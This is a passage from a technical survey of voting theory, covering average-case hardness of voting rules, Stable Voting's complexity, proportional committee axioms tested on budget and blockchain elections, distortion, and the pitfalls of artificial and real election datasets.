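With ten candidates and 10,000 voters, this bound is less than 0.1%. With 100 candidates, it doesn't fall that low until there are about 1.3 million voters.

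This success depends on contests being close, as they are under impartial culture. If *b* beats *a* by a wide margin and rarely stands directly above *a*, the method will return "maybe" however many people vote. Xia and Zheng showed that it still works when votes depart slightly from uniform. At α = 1 − 1/*m* or above, it almost always succeeds if the number of voters is somewhat larger than *m*², whereas Kemeny is hard to compute under the same noise.

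In their other model, voters are sure about their top few candidates and may be unsure about the rest. The adversary can fix the top part of each ballot almost completely, and everything below may be random. Dodgson's rule is then hard to compute again. Young's rule, which looks for the fewest ballot deletions instead of the fewest swaps, is also hard, as are the Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe rules for electing committees.

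| Rule | Top of each ballot nearly fixed | Almost uniform votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | hard | hard |
| Dodgson | hard | easy with enough voters |
| Young | hard | open, though Xia and Zheng conjecture that it is easy on average under impartial culture |

The proof for Dodgson puts a hard election at the top of the ballots and adds many irrelevant candidates below. The noise mostly shuffles these lower candidates, which doesn't change anyone's score, so the result is much like the worst-case result it was meant to improve on. Still, this assumption about noise is plausible, since voters often know their favourites and guess at the rest.

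### Stable Voting and the 30-candidate limit

Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit's Stable Voting finds the winner of an election from the winners of smaller ones. The simpler version removes each candidate in turn and finds who would win among the others. Whenever *x* would win without *y*, it takes *x*'s margin over *y*, which is negative if *x* loses to *y*. The candidate with the largest of these margins wins the whole election. The full version counts these margins only for candidates who are undefeated under Split Cycle, the rule that ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle.

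In a cycle of three, this rule elects the candidate with the narrowest defeat, who in Oakland would again be Hutchinson. For an example with four candidates, suppose *a* beats *b* by 12 votes, *b* beats *c* by 10, *c* beats *a* by 8, *a* beats *d* by 6, *d* beats *b* by 4 and *d* beats *c* by 2.

| Candidate removed | Winner among the others | Winner's margin over the removed candidate |
|---|---|---|
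| *a* | *d* | −6 |
| *b* | *c* | −10 |
| *c* | *a* | −8 |
| *d* | *a* | 6 |

The strongest claim is *a*'s margin of 6 over *d*, so *a* wins.

*Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, 2026) proves that finding the winner under both versions is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. If so, there is in general no short proof of who won that a voter could check quickly.

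The proof uses logical statements of the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z*...". Deciding whether such a statement is true is like deciding whether the first player in a game can force a win. Dickey and colleagues represent each variable by two candidates, and removing one of them sets the variable to true or false. The recursion works through these choices in turn, and a particular candidate wins exactly when the statement is true.

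Despite this, the website stablevoting.org uses the rule for public polls every day. A program can store the winner for each subset of candidates to avoid recomputing it, and a poll with nine options has only 511 subsets. But each extra candidate doubles the number of subsets, to about 34 million for 25 candidates, 1.1 billion for 30 and 1.1 trillion for 40. Dickey and colleagues put the practical limit at around 25 to 30 candidates.

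Stable Voting's worst case affects real users. A Condorcet winner always wins under Stable Voting, so a large poll that has one needs no recursion. But small groups with many options often lack one, as in the online polls where Todd and Volić found none 26% of the time. A club choosing among 40 films may therefore be unable to compute its result.

The 30-candidate limit comes from the best methods so far, not from the theorem. Bredereck's methods for Kemeny reached about the same size in 2009, and newer ones handle profiles with hundreds of candidates. Stable Voting may be harder to improve like this, because simple features of the majorities can be misleading. Dickey and colleagues give a 15-candidate example for the simpler version of the rule, in which a candidate who beats ten of the other 14 loses to one who beats only one.

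### When ties make an easy rule hard

IRV is easy to count once officials have fixed an order for breaking ties, but any fixed order favours some candidates. Parallel-universe tie-breaking avoids this by declaring a candidate a winner if they would win under at least one way of breaking the ties. If ten rounds in a row have a two-way tie for last place, there may be 1,024 different counts. Csar, Lackner and Pichler (2018), in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets*, note that deciding whether a given candidate can win IRV under this form of tie-breaking is NP-hard.

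The same is true of ranked pairs, a rule that goes through the head-to-head majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. The candidate who loses none of the kept contests wins. When majorities are equal, the order in which they are considered can change the winner. Equal majorities are rare in large elections but common in small polls. With 33 voters who rank all nine options, there are 36 contests but only 17 possible margins, so some must coincide. Many of these ties don't affect the winner, and researchers have developed practical search methods for both rules.

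Groups can also avoid the problem by choosing a different rule. The Schulze method compares candidates by the strongest chains of majorities between them, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and has a polynomial-time algorithm. Csar and colleagues computed its winners within minutes for up to 18,400 songs from Spotify charts. River, a recent rule, works like ranked pairs but also skips a majority if its loser has already lost a kept contest. In *Conquering the Multiverse*, Malanowski (2024) proved that this change makes parallel-universe tie-breaking computable in polynomial time.

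## Guarantees for committees and welfare that do not rank rules by performance

Rules for electing committees often have proven guarantees that hold on every profile. But these guarantees are a poor way to choose between rules, because many rules that lack a guarantee still meet it in practice, and some guarantees are so weak that no rule looks good.

### Seats for groups that agree

In an approval-based committee election, voters approve as many candidates as they like and the rule fills *k* seats. Suppose 12 voters have to fill four seats:

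- 7 voters approve *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄
- 3 voters approve *b*₁ and *b*₂
- 2 voters approve *c*₁

Approval voting elects the candidates with the most approvals, so the *a* candidates take every seat. The three *b* voters, a quarter of the electorate, get nothing. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) studies justified representation (JR), which rules this out. With *n* voters and *k* seats, JR requires that any *n*/*k* voters (here, three) who all approve the same candidate include someone who approves a committee member.

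The committee *a*₁, *b*₁, *b*₂, *c*₁ provides JR but looks unfair, because the seven *a* voters get one seat and the three *b* voters get two. Extended justified representation (EJR) excludes this committee. EJR requires that if at least ℓ*n*/*k* voters all approve the same ℓ or more candidates, at least one of those voters approves at least ℓ committee members. For ℓ = 2, the group must have at least six voters. The seven *a* voters are enough, but none of them approves two members of this committee. The committee *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, *b*₁ provides EJR.

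Markus Brill and Jannik Peters later proposed a stronger version, EJR+, in which the group only has to agree on one unelected candidate. EJR+ is also easier to check, because it only requires counting, for each unelected candidate and each ℓ, the supporters who approve fewer than ℓ committee members. The committee fails if any count reaches ℓ*n*/*k*. No fast method for checking EJR is known or expected.

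Several rules are designed for this kind of proportionality. Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives a committee 1 point for the first member each voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and elects the committee with the most points. It guarantees EJR but is NP-hard to compute. Sequential PAV, which adds one candidate at a time, is fast but doesn't even guarantee JR.

The Method of Equal Shares, which guarantees EJR+, gives voters equal amounts of play money. If a seat costs $12 and each voter has $4, the *a* voters have $28 and buy two seats, and the *b* voters spend their $12 on one. The *c* voters have only $8. One way to fill the last seat is to give every voter more money at the same rate until some group can afford a candidate. The *a* voters have $4 left between them and need about $1.14 more each, while the *c* voters need $2 more each, so *a*₃ gets the seat.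 Phragmén's sequential rule starts everyone at $0 and fills every seat this way. It guarantees JR but not EJR. In this example, all four rules elect three *a* candidates and one *b*.

### Random committees often pass

How often a random committee satisfies these axioms depends on how the votes are generated. In *An Experimental View on Committees Providing Justified Representation*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2019) generated elections with 100 candidates, 100 voters and ten seats, and drew one committee at random from each. Under an approval version of impartial culture, where each voter approves each candidate with the same probability *p*, at least 80% of the committees provided JR whatever *p* was, and all of those also provided EJR. The axioms were harder to satisfy when voters and candidates were random points and voters approved the candidates near them, with the share of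 committees providing EJR falling as low as 19.8% on a square and 14.2% on a line.

A rough calculation explains the first result. With *p* = 0.1, a voter approves no one on a random committee of ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Of the 35 or so voters without a representative, 3.5 on average approve any given candidate outside the committee, but JR is violated only if at least ten of them approve the same one. The chance of that is about 0.3% for each of the 90 outside candidates, so roughly four in five committees satisfy JR.

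Another reason, given by Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, is that a few well-chosen candidates, usually fewer than half the committee, are enough to secure JR, whoever fills the other seats. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) proved in *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* that groups smaller than *k*/2 are likely to be enough under impartial culture. There must be many such groups to explain the high pass rates, because a random committee of ten from 100 candidates contains any particular four only about once in 19,000 draws.

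The axioms also leave a very wide choice of committees. Every candidate with at least one approval belongs to some committee that provides EJR. Some JR committees in the experiment satisfied voters well and others poorly, and the researchers concluded that choosing a good committee takes further criteria.

### Votes on city budgets

Random votes may make the axioms look easier to satisfy than they are. In *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025) used 369 participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on the projects their city should fund. They took the elections from Pabulib, a public library of this data, ignored the projects' costs and set *k* to half the number of projects.

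In 56 of the 360 elections where the estimates finished, at most 5% of committees satisfied EJR+. In 24 elections, at most 25% satisfied JR. The axioms can therefore exclude most committees in real data, though they excluded few in many of the elections.

The results can depend erratically on the committee size *k*. In a 2017 vote from the Warsaw district of Praga-Północ, adding one seat drastically changed the share of acceptable committees. The researchers set *k* to half the number of projects because that gave the most elections in which the axioms mattered, but the overall pattern was similar for other choices.

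Even when few committees satisfy EJR+, they may share few members. In 189 of the 269 elections the researchers could solve, two committees with no members in common both satisfied it. Each committee contained half the projects, so the city could have funded one half or nearly all of the rest without violating the axiom.

### Rules that meet guarantees they don't make

A rule doesn't pick its committee at random, so it can do much better than these shares. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 rules on 6,000 elections, each with 100 candidates, 100 voters and ten seats. The table shows how often five of the rules provided EJR in four of the six data sets. The budget elections are random samples from 21 Pabulib votes. In the party model, each voter approves all ten candidates of one of ten parties.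 The Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises the number of voters who approve at least one member.

| Rule | Guarantee | City budgets | Points on a square | Points on a line | Ten parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Shares | EJR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phragmén | JR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential PAV | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | JR | 100% | 98% | 98% | 4% |
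| Approval voting | none | 98% | 12% | 1% | 8% |

Sequential PAV provided EJR in all 6,000 elections. The profiles where it fails seem to be rare, as with many of the single-winner rules. Approval voting also did well on the budget data, but it nearly always failed in the party model, where the largest party takes all ten seats and any other party with ten voters is denied the seat EJR guarantees it. Chamberlin–Courant instead spreads the seats too widely across the parties, so a party with 20 voters may get only one.

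The Polkadot blockchain, a shared digital ledger, holds committee elections every day to choose the operators who run it, with each voter weighted by how much of the network's currency they hold. In *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice*, Boehmer, Brill and colleagues (2023) recomputed 496 of these elections with 300 seats, about 1,000 candidates and between 18,000 and 48,000 voters. Equal Shares, sequential PAV, Phragmén and its relative Phragmms satisfied EJR+ in every election, although only Equal Shares guarantees it.

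Approval voting violated even JR in all 496 elections. On average, 28 unelected candidates had enough unrepresented supporters to deserve a seat. Yet its committees shared, on average, at least 262 of their 300 members with the committees chosen by any other rule, so a quick comparison of the winners wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Approval voting probably does worse here than on city budgets because the electorate is more divided. The 31 largest voters hold over half the total weight. They often represent companies that run their own candidates, and their approvals often don't overlap.

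### Measures that separate the proportional rules

JR and EJR+ distinguish approval voting from the proportional rules when voters form separate blocs, but they can't be used to choose among the proportional rules if all of them pass every time. Researchers have therefore started to measure how far a committee is from violating an axiom, or how badly it violates one.

The simplest approach is to count the unelected candidates with a justified complaint. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) compares rules on participatory budgets this way, using a slightly weaker form of EJR+.

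Another measure is a group's average satisfaction, which is the average number of committee members its voters approve. If a group is large enough for ℓ seats and its voters all approve the same unelected candidate, EJR+ guarantees it an average satisfaction of at least (ℓ − 1)/2, and no rule can guarantee more than ℓ − 1. On Polkadot, even the worst-off groups averaged more than ℓ − 1 under all four proportional rules. Sequential PAV did slightly better than the other three, although it is the only one that does not guarantee JR.

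Priceability tests whether voters had equal influence. A committee is priceable if voters with equal budgets could buy every seat at the same price, paying only for members they approve, and the supporters of each unelected candidate would together have no more than the price of one seat left. Suppose each voter in the 12-voter example has $1. If approval voting elects *a*₁ to *a*₄, the *a* voters have $7 for four seats, so they can pay at most $1.75 per seat. The *b* voters still have $3, which is more than that, so the committee is not priceable.

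Equal Shares, Phragmén and Phragmms always pass this test. Sequential PAV failed it in 169 of the 496 Polkadot elections, sometimes by a wide margin, so it ranks last of the four on priceability, although it ranks first on average satisfaction. EJR+ reflects neither difference.

Equal Shares satisfies the EJR axiom for participatory budgets and Phragmén doesn't, but Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis (2026), in *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting*, found that the two rules have the same worst-case guarantees, up to small constant factors, on a finer measure, average satisfaction. On 100 real elections, Phragmén did slightly better once both rules had spent any leftover money. Both clearly beat the greedy rule that many cities use, which funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, also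 found that Equal Shares would give considerably fairer results than the greedy rule.

The greedy rule still has an advantage, since it aims for the highest total satisfaction. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (Baychkov, Brill and Utke, 2026) proposes combining it with Equal Shares, for example by letting the greedy rule spend 60% of the budget and Equal Shares the rest. The paper also defines degrees of the proportionality axiom. An outcome that satisfies it at 40%, for example, gives groups what they could claim if the budget were only 40% as large. A city can then compare how much proportionality it gives up with how much total satisfaction it gains. In experiments on real budgets, some mixtures did well on both.

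### Welfare when a rule sees only rankings

Distortion is the largest factor by which the best candidate's total satisfaction can exceed the winner's. It has a different problem, because few rules do well by this measure. Suppose each voter has one point of satisfaction to divide among *m* candidates. Plurality then has distortion of order *m*², and even the best rule that uses chance has distortion of order √*m*, according to earlier results that Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) summarise in *Beyond the worst case: Distortion in impartial culture electorates*.

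One profile shows why rules that don't use chance do so badly. Ninety voters rank ten candidates. They form nine groups of ten, each with a different favourite, and everyone ranks *b* second.

- If the rule elects *b*, suppose every voter cares only about their favourite. Then *b* brings no satisfaction at all, and the ratio is infinite.
- If the rule elects one of the favourites, say *a*, suppose *a*'s ten supporters value all the candidates equally, at 0.1 each. The other 80 voters split their point between their own favourite and *b*. Then *a* brings a total of 1, and *b* brings 40 + 1 = 41.

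No voting rule that doesn't use randomness can guarantee a distortion below *m*(*m* − 2)/2 + 1 with *m* candidates, which is 41 for ten candidates. Plurality's distortion therefore has the best possible order of growth among such rules.

This is an odd recommendation for plurality, because most people looking at the ballots in the example would probably prefer *b* to a candidate with ten supporters. *b* beats every rival by 80 to 10, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects *b*, and Borda does too. All of these rules have infinite distortion, because the ballots don't rule out that voters are indifferent to their second choice.

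### Average distortion

Caragiannis and Fehrs replaced the worst case with an average. In their model, each voter's value for each candidate is drawn independently from one distribution, which produces impartial culture rankings. The average distortion is the expected satisfaction from the best candidate divided by the expected satisfaction from the winner. For every voting rule, the average distortion is still of order *m* under some distribution that yields only the values 0 and 1.

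The proof uses an electorate in which almost every voter is indifferent between the candidates. With *n* voters and *m* candidates, each voter's value for each candidate is 1 with probability 1/(*nm*) and 0 otherwise, so the whole election contains one 1 on average. The probability of at least one 1 is about 63%, so the best candidate's total value averages at least 0.63. A voter with a 1 ranks that candidate first, but everyone else ranks the candidates at random, so the ballots don't show who has the 1. If *n* is large enough, the winner's total value averages at most 4/*m* under any rule. With 100 candidates, the best candidate's average is at least 15.8 times the winner's.

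A rule that ignores the ballots and picks a winner at random never has an average distortion above *m*, so by this standard it is close to the best. But if values are uniform between 0 and 1, the same rule has an average distortion of at most 2. Neither result helps much in choosing a rule, because every rule does badly in the first case and even a random pick does reasonably well in the second.

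One can instead look for the rule with the highest expected welfare under a given distribution of values. Boutilier and colleagues, whose model Caragiannis and Fehrs adopted, showed that this rule always gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, equal to the average value of the candidate ranked there. With three candidates and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the averages are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which are evenly spaced, so Borda is best. If each value is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, first place is worth about 0.003 and second place about 0.000003, so the best rule is almost exactly plurality. Whether Borda or plurality gives higher expected welfare therefore depends on how often voters care about more than one candidate, which their rankings don't reveal.

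Gonczarowski and colleagues looked for a rule that doesn't require knowing the distribution of values. They proposed binomial voting, which is essentially the best rule when each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With four candidates, it gives 15, 11, 5 and 1 points, from first place to last. They showed that when values lie between 0 and 1, its expected distortion is close to the lowest possible, even on the least favourable profile.

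Getting more information from voters can help more than using a better rule. Caragiannis and Fehrs designed a method that asks each voter how much they value just one candidate. When all values are 0 or 1, its average distortion stays below a constant, however many candidates there are. In the worst case, no deterministic method that asks one such question per voter can do better than order √*m*, where *m* is the number of candidates. The benefit of asking therefore appears in the average-case analysis but not in the worst-case bounds.

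### Exact worst cases for small elections

A guarantee for elections of every size can be needlessly weak for a particular size. In *MILP the Gap*, Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026) calculate exact worst cases for small elections. They study committees elected with ranked ballots, and measure a committee's instability by the largest share of voters who prefer the same outsider to every member. With Condorcet's three ballots, any single winner has an instability of 2/3. Any committee of two has an instability of only 1/3, because just one voter ranks the remaining candidate first.

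Researchers conjecture that there is always a committee of *k* members with an instability below 2/(*k* + 1). No smaller bound could hold for every number of candidates. For three members, the conjectured bound is 50%, while the best general theorem gives about 61.5%.

Zilberstein and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the electorate whose best committee is as unstable as possible. The other variables are the shares of voters who hold each ranking, so one calculation covers every number of voters. For each possible committee, variables equal to 0 or 1 select one candidate outside it as its challenger. The program maximises a share α such that at least that share of voters prefers each challenger to the whole committee it faces.

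| Candidates | 1 member | 2 members | 3 members | 4 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 40% | 25% | – |
| 5 | 80% | 46.7% | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 83.3% | 50% | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| 2/(*k* + 1) | 100% | 66.7% | 50% | 40% |

A club that elects three of six candidates can therefore always find a committee such that, for each outsider, at most a third of the voters prefer that outsider to all three members. With up to eight candidates and at least three seats, the club can always find a committee that keeps this share below half.

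These bounds are still worst cases, and the electorates that attain them may never occur. But the bounds hold without any assumption about how people vote, and they fit a small group much more closely than a bound that also covers thousands of candidates. Earlier computer searches had to fix the number of voters in advance, and the largest elections in one of them had 12 voters.

The new method can't handle much larger cases yet because the number of rankings grows quickly. With eight candidates and three members, the program ran out of time and could only narrow the answer to between 37.5% and 44.4%.

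### Why keep guarantees at all?

The record of approval voting suggests that a proof that Equal Shares must provide EJR is useful, even if sequential PAV always provides it in experiments. Approval voting provided EJR in 98% of the samples from city budgets but in none of the Polkadot elections. Someone who had tested it only on budgets would have had no warning of those failures. A guarantee holds even if next year's voters differ from last year's, or form blocs once they learn how the rule works. The EOS blockchain elects its operators by approval voting, and Boehmer, Brill and colleagues note complaints that power there has become too centralised, arguably because of that rule.

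Frequencies also don't show who loses out. If a rule fails some group in 2% of elections, it may be the same neighbourhood each time. Under JR or EJR+, that neighbourhood can prove its complaint with a simple count of the ballots. A stronger guarantee is possible for approval ballots. Zilberstein and colleagues mention that Becker, Greger and Peters proved in 2026 that some committee always lies in the core. This means no group with *x*% of the voters could choose *x*% of the seats in a way that all its members would prefer to that committee.

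This protection does not cover the two *c* voters in the 12-voter example, who are too few to claim a seat, so a rule can satisfy EJR without representing them. Equal Shares is also harder to explain than counting approvals, but it performs nearly as well as other proportional rules. On Polkadot, its committees shared 295 of 300 members, on average, with those of Phragmén's rule. When two rules perform almost identically, a guarantee that only one of them offers is a good reason to prefer that rule.

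The same defence works less well for distortion when voters' values can be anything. A guarantee that the best candidate would bring at most about 50 times as much satisfaction as the winner protects hardly anyone, and requiring it would rule out Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule. A modest assumption about how much voters value their second choices seems a better basis for choosing a rule here than no assumption.

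## What test elections can and cannot show

Unlike a worst-case theorem, which covers every profile, an experiment covers only the profiles that researchers generated or collected. A simulation of a million random profiles can estimate a rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but only for the model that generated the profiles. Adding more profiles would not show how far that model is from real elections.

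### Which votes researchers use

In their guide to such experiments, Boehmer and colleagues searched the papers that three large AI conferences published between 2010 and 2023. They found 163 with experiments on elections, of which 130 used ranked ballots. The table shows the most common models in those 130 papers, many of which used more than one model.

| Vote model | Share of papers |
|---|---|
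| Impartial culture | 54.6% |
| Mallows | 28.5% |
| Voters and candidates as points in space | 20.0% |
| Urn | 15.3% |
| Single-peaked | 9.2% |

About 62% of the papers used no real votes, and 16% used only impartial culture. Impartial culture is popular partly because it has no parameters to set, so every experiment that uses it draws from the same distribution and the results are easy to compare. Boehmer and colleagues accept it as a benchmark but strongly encourage researchers to add other sources. They suggest real ballots, random points in several dimensions, urn votes with a small α, and a normalised form of the Mallows model.

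The Mallows model needs normalising because the same φ produces different levels of agreement among voters depending on the number of candidates. At φ = 0.5 with three candidates, a ballot disagrees with the central ranking on 0.9 pairs of candidates on average, which is 60% of the average for a completely random ballot. This percentage falls to 32% with ten candidates and 4% with 100. If a researcher keeps φ at 0.5 and adds candidates to see whether a problem gets harder, the voters therefore also agree more. The normalised parameter is this percentage, and the researcher works out the φ that produces it for each number of candidates.

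Phung and Hamel tested their method for the Kemeny rule on elections with 500 candidates and φ between 0.75 and 0.95. The normalised values are only about 0.02 to 0.14, so the voters disagreed much less than a reader might assume from the raw φ.

The elections in these papers also come in typical sizes. Some resemble political elections, with up to 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters, and others resemble small committees, with up to 30 candidates and 30 voters. Studies of rules for electing committees often use 100 to 500 candidates and as many voters, which Boehmer and colleagues admit is not very realistic. In another group of papers, a few experts or search engines rank many items, usually to recover a correct ranking. Most of these papers generate votes by impartial culture, under which there is no correct ranking.

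### Measuring how similar two elections are

To choose test elections that differ from one another, a researcher needs a way to compare them. Szufa and colleagues developed a "map of elections", in which each election is a point and similar elections are close together. The names of the candidates and voters don't matter, so researchers can use the map to compare a mayoral race with a sushi survey.

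Their distance compares two elections by the share of voters who put each candidate in each position. It pairs the candidates of one election with those of the other so that the two elections look as alike as possible. For each pair, it then counts how much of the vote has to move, and by how many positions, to turn one candidate's shares into the other's.

Suppose everyone in one election ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other election consists of Condorcet's three ballots, where every candidate is first once, second once and third once. To match the second election, a third of *a*'s votes must move down one position and another third must move down two, which adds 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 to the distance. Candidate *c* also adds 1, and *b* adds 2/3 because a third of its votes move up one position and a third move down one. The total is 8/3, the largest possible distance between two elections with three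 candidates.

This distance is quick to compute but ignores how each ballot ranks the candidates relative to one another. If all six rankings are equally common, every candidate is again first, second and third equally often, so the distance from Condorcet's ballots is zero. Yet Condorcet's ballots produce a majority cycle with margins of 2 to 1, while the six equally common rankings produce a tie in every head-to-head contest. A more exact distance, based on swaps of neighbouring candidates, can tell the two elections apart, but it is NP-hard to compute. Using it to map elections with just ten candidates and 50 voters took several weeks on a powerful computing cluster.

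Szufa and colleagues draw the map with an algorithm that treats each distance as a spring and lets the points settle. A flat map can't reproduce every distance, and the distances on this one are wrong by 20–26% on average.

Some artificial elections serve as landmarks:

- Identity: all voters have the same ranking.
- Uniformity: every ranking is equally common.
- Antagonism: half the voters have one ranking and the other half have its reverse.
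- Stratification: all voters agree on which candidates belong in the top half, but on nothing else.

Impartial culture covers only a small area near uniformity. Urn and Mallows elections form two paths from uniformity to identity, depending on their parameters.

### How results change across the map

Szufa and colleagues used the map to study 480 generated elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters each. Only one of the 20 impartial culture elections had a Condorcet winner, compared with 55% of the whole collection.

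They also timed an integer-programming solver on two NP-hard rules, Dodgson's rule and Harmonic Borda (a version of proportional approval voting for ranked ballots). The table shows average times for six of the vote models.

| Vote model | Harmonic Borda | Dodgson |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 156 s | 251 s |
| Points on a four-dimensional sphere | 1,614 s | 232 s |
| Points in a ten-dimensional cube | 12 s | 249 s |
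| Mallows | 17 s | 264 s |
| Urn | 11 s | 30 s |
| Caterpillar | 45 s | 513 s |

Testing Harmonic Borda only on impartial culture would make it look about ten times slower than it is on most of the other models. The sphere elections lie close to impartial culture on the map but took ten times longer on average than impartial culture elections, so closeness on the map doesn't guarantee similar running times. The sphere average is also unstable, because one five-hour election accounts for more than half of it.

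In the caterpillar model, each voter puts candidate 1 either first or last, then puts candidate 2 at the top or bottom of the remaining places, and so on. These elections took the longest to solve under Dodgson's rule, at 513 seconds, although such orderly votes would be expected to be easy. Almost all of them had a Condorcet winner, who automatically wins under Dodgson's rule, so a quick check of the head-to-head results would have settled them. The long running time therefore reflects this way of using the solver more than any difficulty in the rule.

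The choice of model can also affect which voting rule looks best. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 voting systems and found that IRV and its variants were generally the most resistant to manipulation, but this did not seem to hold when votes were single-peaked.

Different ways of generating single-peaked votes can produce quite different electorates. One common method draws each vote uniformly from all single-peaked rankings. With 11 candidates, the middle one then gets about 25% of first places, and a candidate at either end gets 0.1%. Another method draws the voter's favourite uniformly, so every candidate gets about 9%, and then repeatedly adds the next candidate to the left or right at random. IRV is more likely to eliminate a centrist Condorcet winner under the second method, and when it does, a majority can manipulate the result. How well IRV does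 on single-peaked votes therefore probably depends on which method the researcher picks.

### Where real elections fall

Early maps could show real elections only after researchers had heavily edited the data. Szufa and colleagues used collections with at least ten candidates and fairly complete votes, then cut every election to ten candidates and 100 voters.

*Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* avoids this by comparing elections on three features. Agreement is the average margin of the head-to-head contests, as a share of the voters, with an adjustment for pairs that many voters leave unranked. Polarisation measures how much better two ballots can represent the whole electorate than one can. Diversity measures how far voters are from even the best few representative ballots. Condorcet's three ballots have an agreement of 1/3, while an election with all six rankings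 equally common has an agreement of 0, so the new distance between them is greater than zero.

On the resulting map, most PrefLib elections lie among three kinds of artificial ones:

- random points in cubes of two to ten dimensions
- Mallows votes with a normalised parameter of 0.2 to 0.7
- urn votes with α between 0.2 and 0.5, where the second voter copies the first with a probability of roughly 1/6 to 1/3

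This result contradicts some earlier papers, which argued that the urn model is unrealistic. One area of the map contains many real elections but none generated by the tested models.

By this standard, Phung and Hamel's artificial votes were more orderly than most real ones. Their success at breaking the artificial profiles into small blocks is therefore weaker evidence about real data than their results on PrefLib profiles.

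No PrefLib election lies near antagonism. The presidential elections of the American Psychological Association come a little closer than most, because of some tension between academics and clinicians. This doesn't establish that strongly divided electorates are rare, because PrefLib can include only elections with available rankings, and most countries don't use ranked ballots for national elections. Sharp divisions do occur in votes on the Polkadot blockchain, where large voters often approved entirely separate sets of candidates.

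### What PrefLib contains

PrefLib's collections differ widely in size and purpose. Its data from the 2002 Irish general election covers constituencies with 9 to 14 candidates and about 30,000 to 64,000 voters, most of whom ranked only some of the candidates. In its sushi survey, which the papers in the guide used more often than any other real data, people ranked their ten favourites out of 100 types. Some of its web-search elections have only four votes each.

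A figure such as "95% of PrefLib elections" depends heavily on which files a researcher includes. One large addition to the library consists mostly of elections with 8 to 31 voters and 100 to 499 candidates. If each file counts once, these can easily outweigh the political elections. The ideal test of a slow algorithm would use elections where thousands of people rank dozens of candidates completely, but PrefLib has few of these.

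Anyone comparing elections must also choose how to interpret incomplete rankings. The newer map treats the candidates a voter left out as tied, while the older distance, once extended to such ballots, treats the voter as having a preference but not reporting it. Neither interpretation fits a Formula 1 driver who is missing from a race's ranking because of an engine failure. When the researchers imitated such gaps by randomly removing half the candidates from each artificial vote, all the elections ended up close to uniformity, however orderly they had been before.

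### Ten rankings stretched to 128 voters

When real elections are too small for a test, researchers sometimes enlarge them. Walsh wanted to test the manipulation of IRV with up to 128 candidates and 128 voters, but had only ten NASA teams' rankings of 32 spacecraft trajectories. To get more than ten voters, he drew repeatedly from the ten rankings. To get more than 32 candidates, he made copies of each trajectory and placed them next to one another in each voter's ranking, in a random order.

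With 128 candidates, there are four copies of each trajectory. The ten teams have at most ten different favourites, so at most 40 candidates can have any first places, and at least 88 have none. IRV eliminates these before anyone else, except for one that the manipulator may be keeping in the race. The search therefore has far fewer than 128 serious candidates to consider, which could make manipulation look easier to compute than it would be if all 128 had real support.

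Copying candidates also makes it less clear what a successful manipulation means. Walsh's other real data came from a hiring committee that ranked three people, and he expanded it to as many as 48 candidates by using up to 16 copies of each person. A manipulator who makes a chosen candidate win may only have changed which copy of the same person wins.

Walsh defends the method by pointing out that near-copies do appear in real elections. He retells a story from Nicolaus Tideman, who won a vote for class treasurer at age 12 by nominating his main rival's best friend. However, that story involves only one extra candidate rather than 15. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the stretched data, since the search was also short when the votes came from impartial culture and the urn model.

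### 162 elections turned into 10,044 profiles

Durand made many versions of each election rather than enlarging it. The 10,044 FairVote profiles are 62 versions of each of 162 American elections, with different random completions of the partial rankings. This reduces the error from any one random completion, but the sample is still only 162 elections.

IRV's manipulability rate of 3.7% therefore comes from about six elections. If the 162 elections were a random sample of similar elections, the true rate could be between about 2% and 8%. Treating all 10,044 profiles as independent would wrongly narrow this range to 3.3–4.1%. The data also leave out ten elections with more than 11 candidates, which would have taken too long to analyse. Even if IRV were manipulable in all ten, its overall rate would be about 9%.

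Random completion can also favour one rule over another. In Alaska's 2022 special election, about 11,300 of Begich's ballots passed to neither Palin nor Peltola. Random completion would rank Palin above Peltola on about half of them, adding about 5,650 voters to a possible coalition for Palin. Under plurality, this can only make manipulation look easier, because it adds potential manipulators without changing Peltola's first-place votes. Under IRV, the other 5,650 or so ballots would pass to Peltola if Begich were eliminated, which offsets much of the effect. If these voters were really indifferent between Palin and Peltola, random completion would exaggerate IRV's advantage over plurality in resisting manipulation.

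The Netflix profiles have a milder version of this problem. Users could give only one to five stars, so anyone who rated 11 films must have tied at least seven of the 55 pairs, and those ties are also broken at random. IRV also does best in the Netflix data, which suggests that random completion doesn't explain all of its advantage.

### When the recorded ballots are already strategic

Realistic ballots can still give misleading results if voters didn't cast them sincerely. Researchers who measure manipulability usually treat the recorded ballots as the voters' true preferences and ask who could gain by casting a different ballot.

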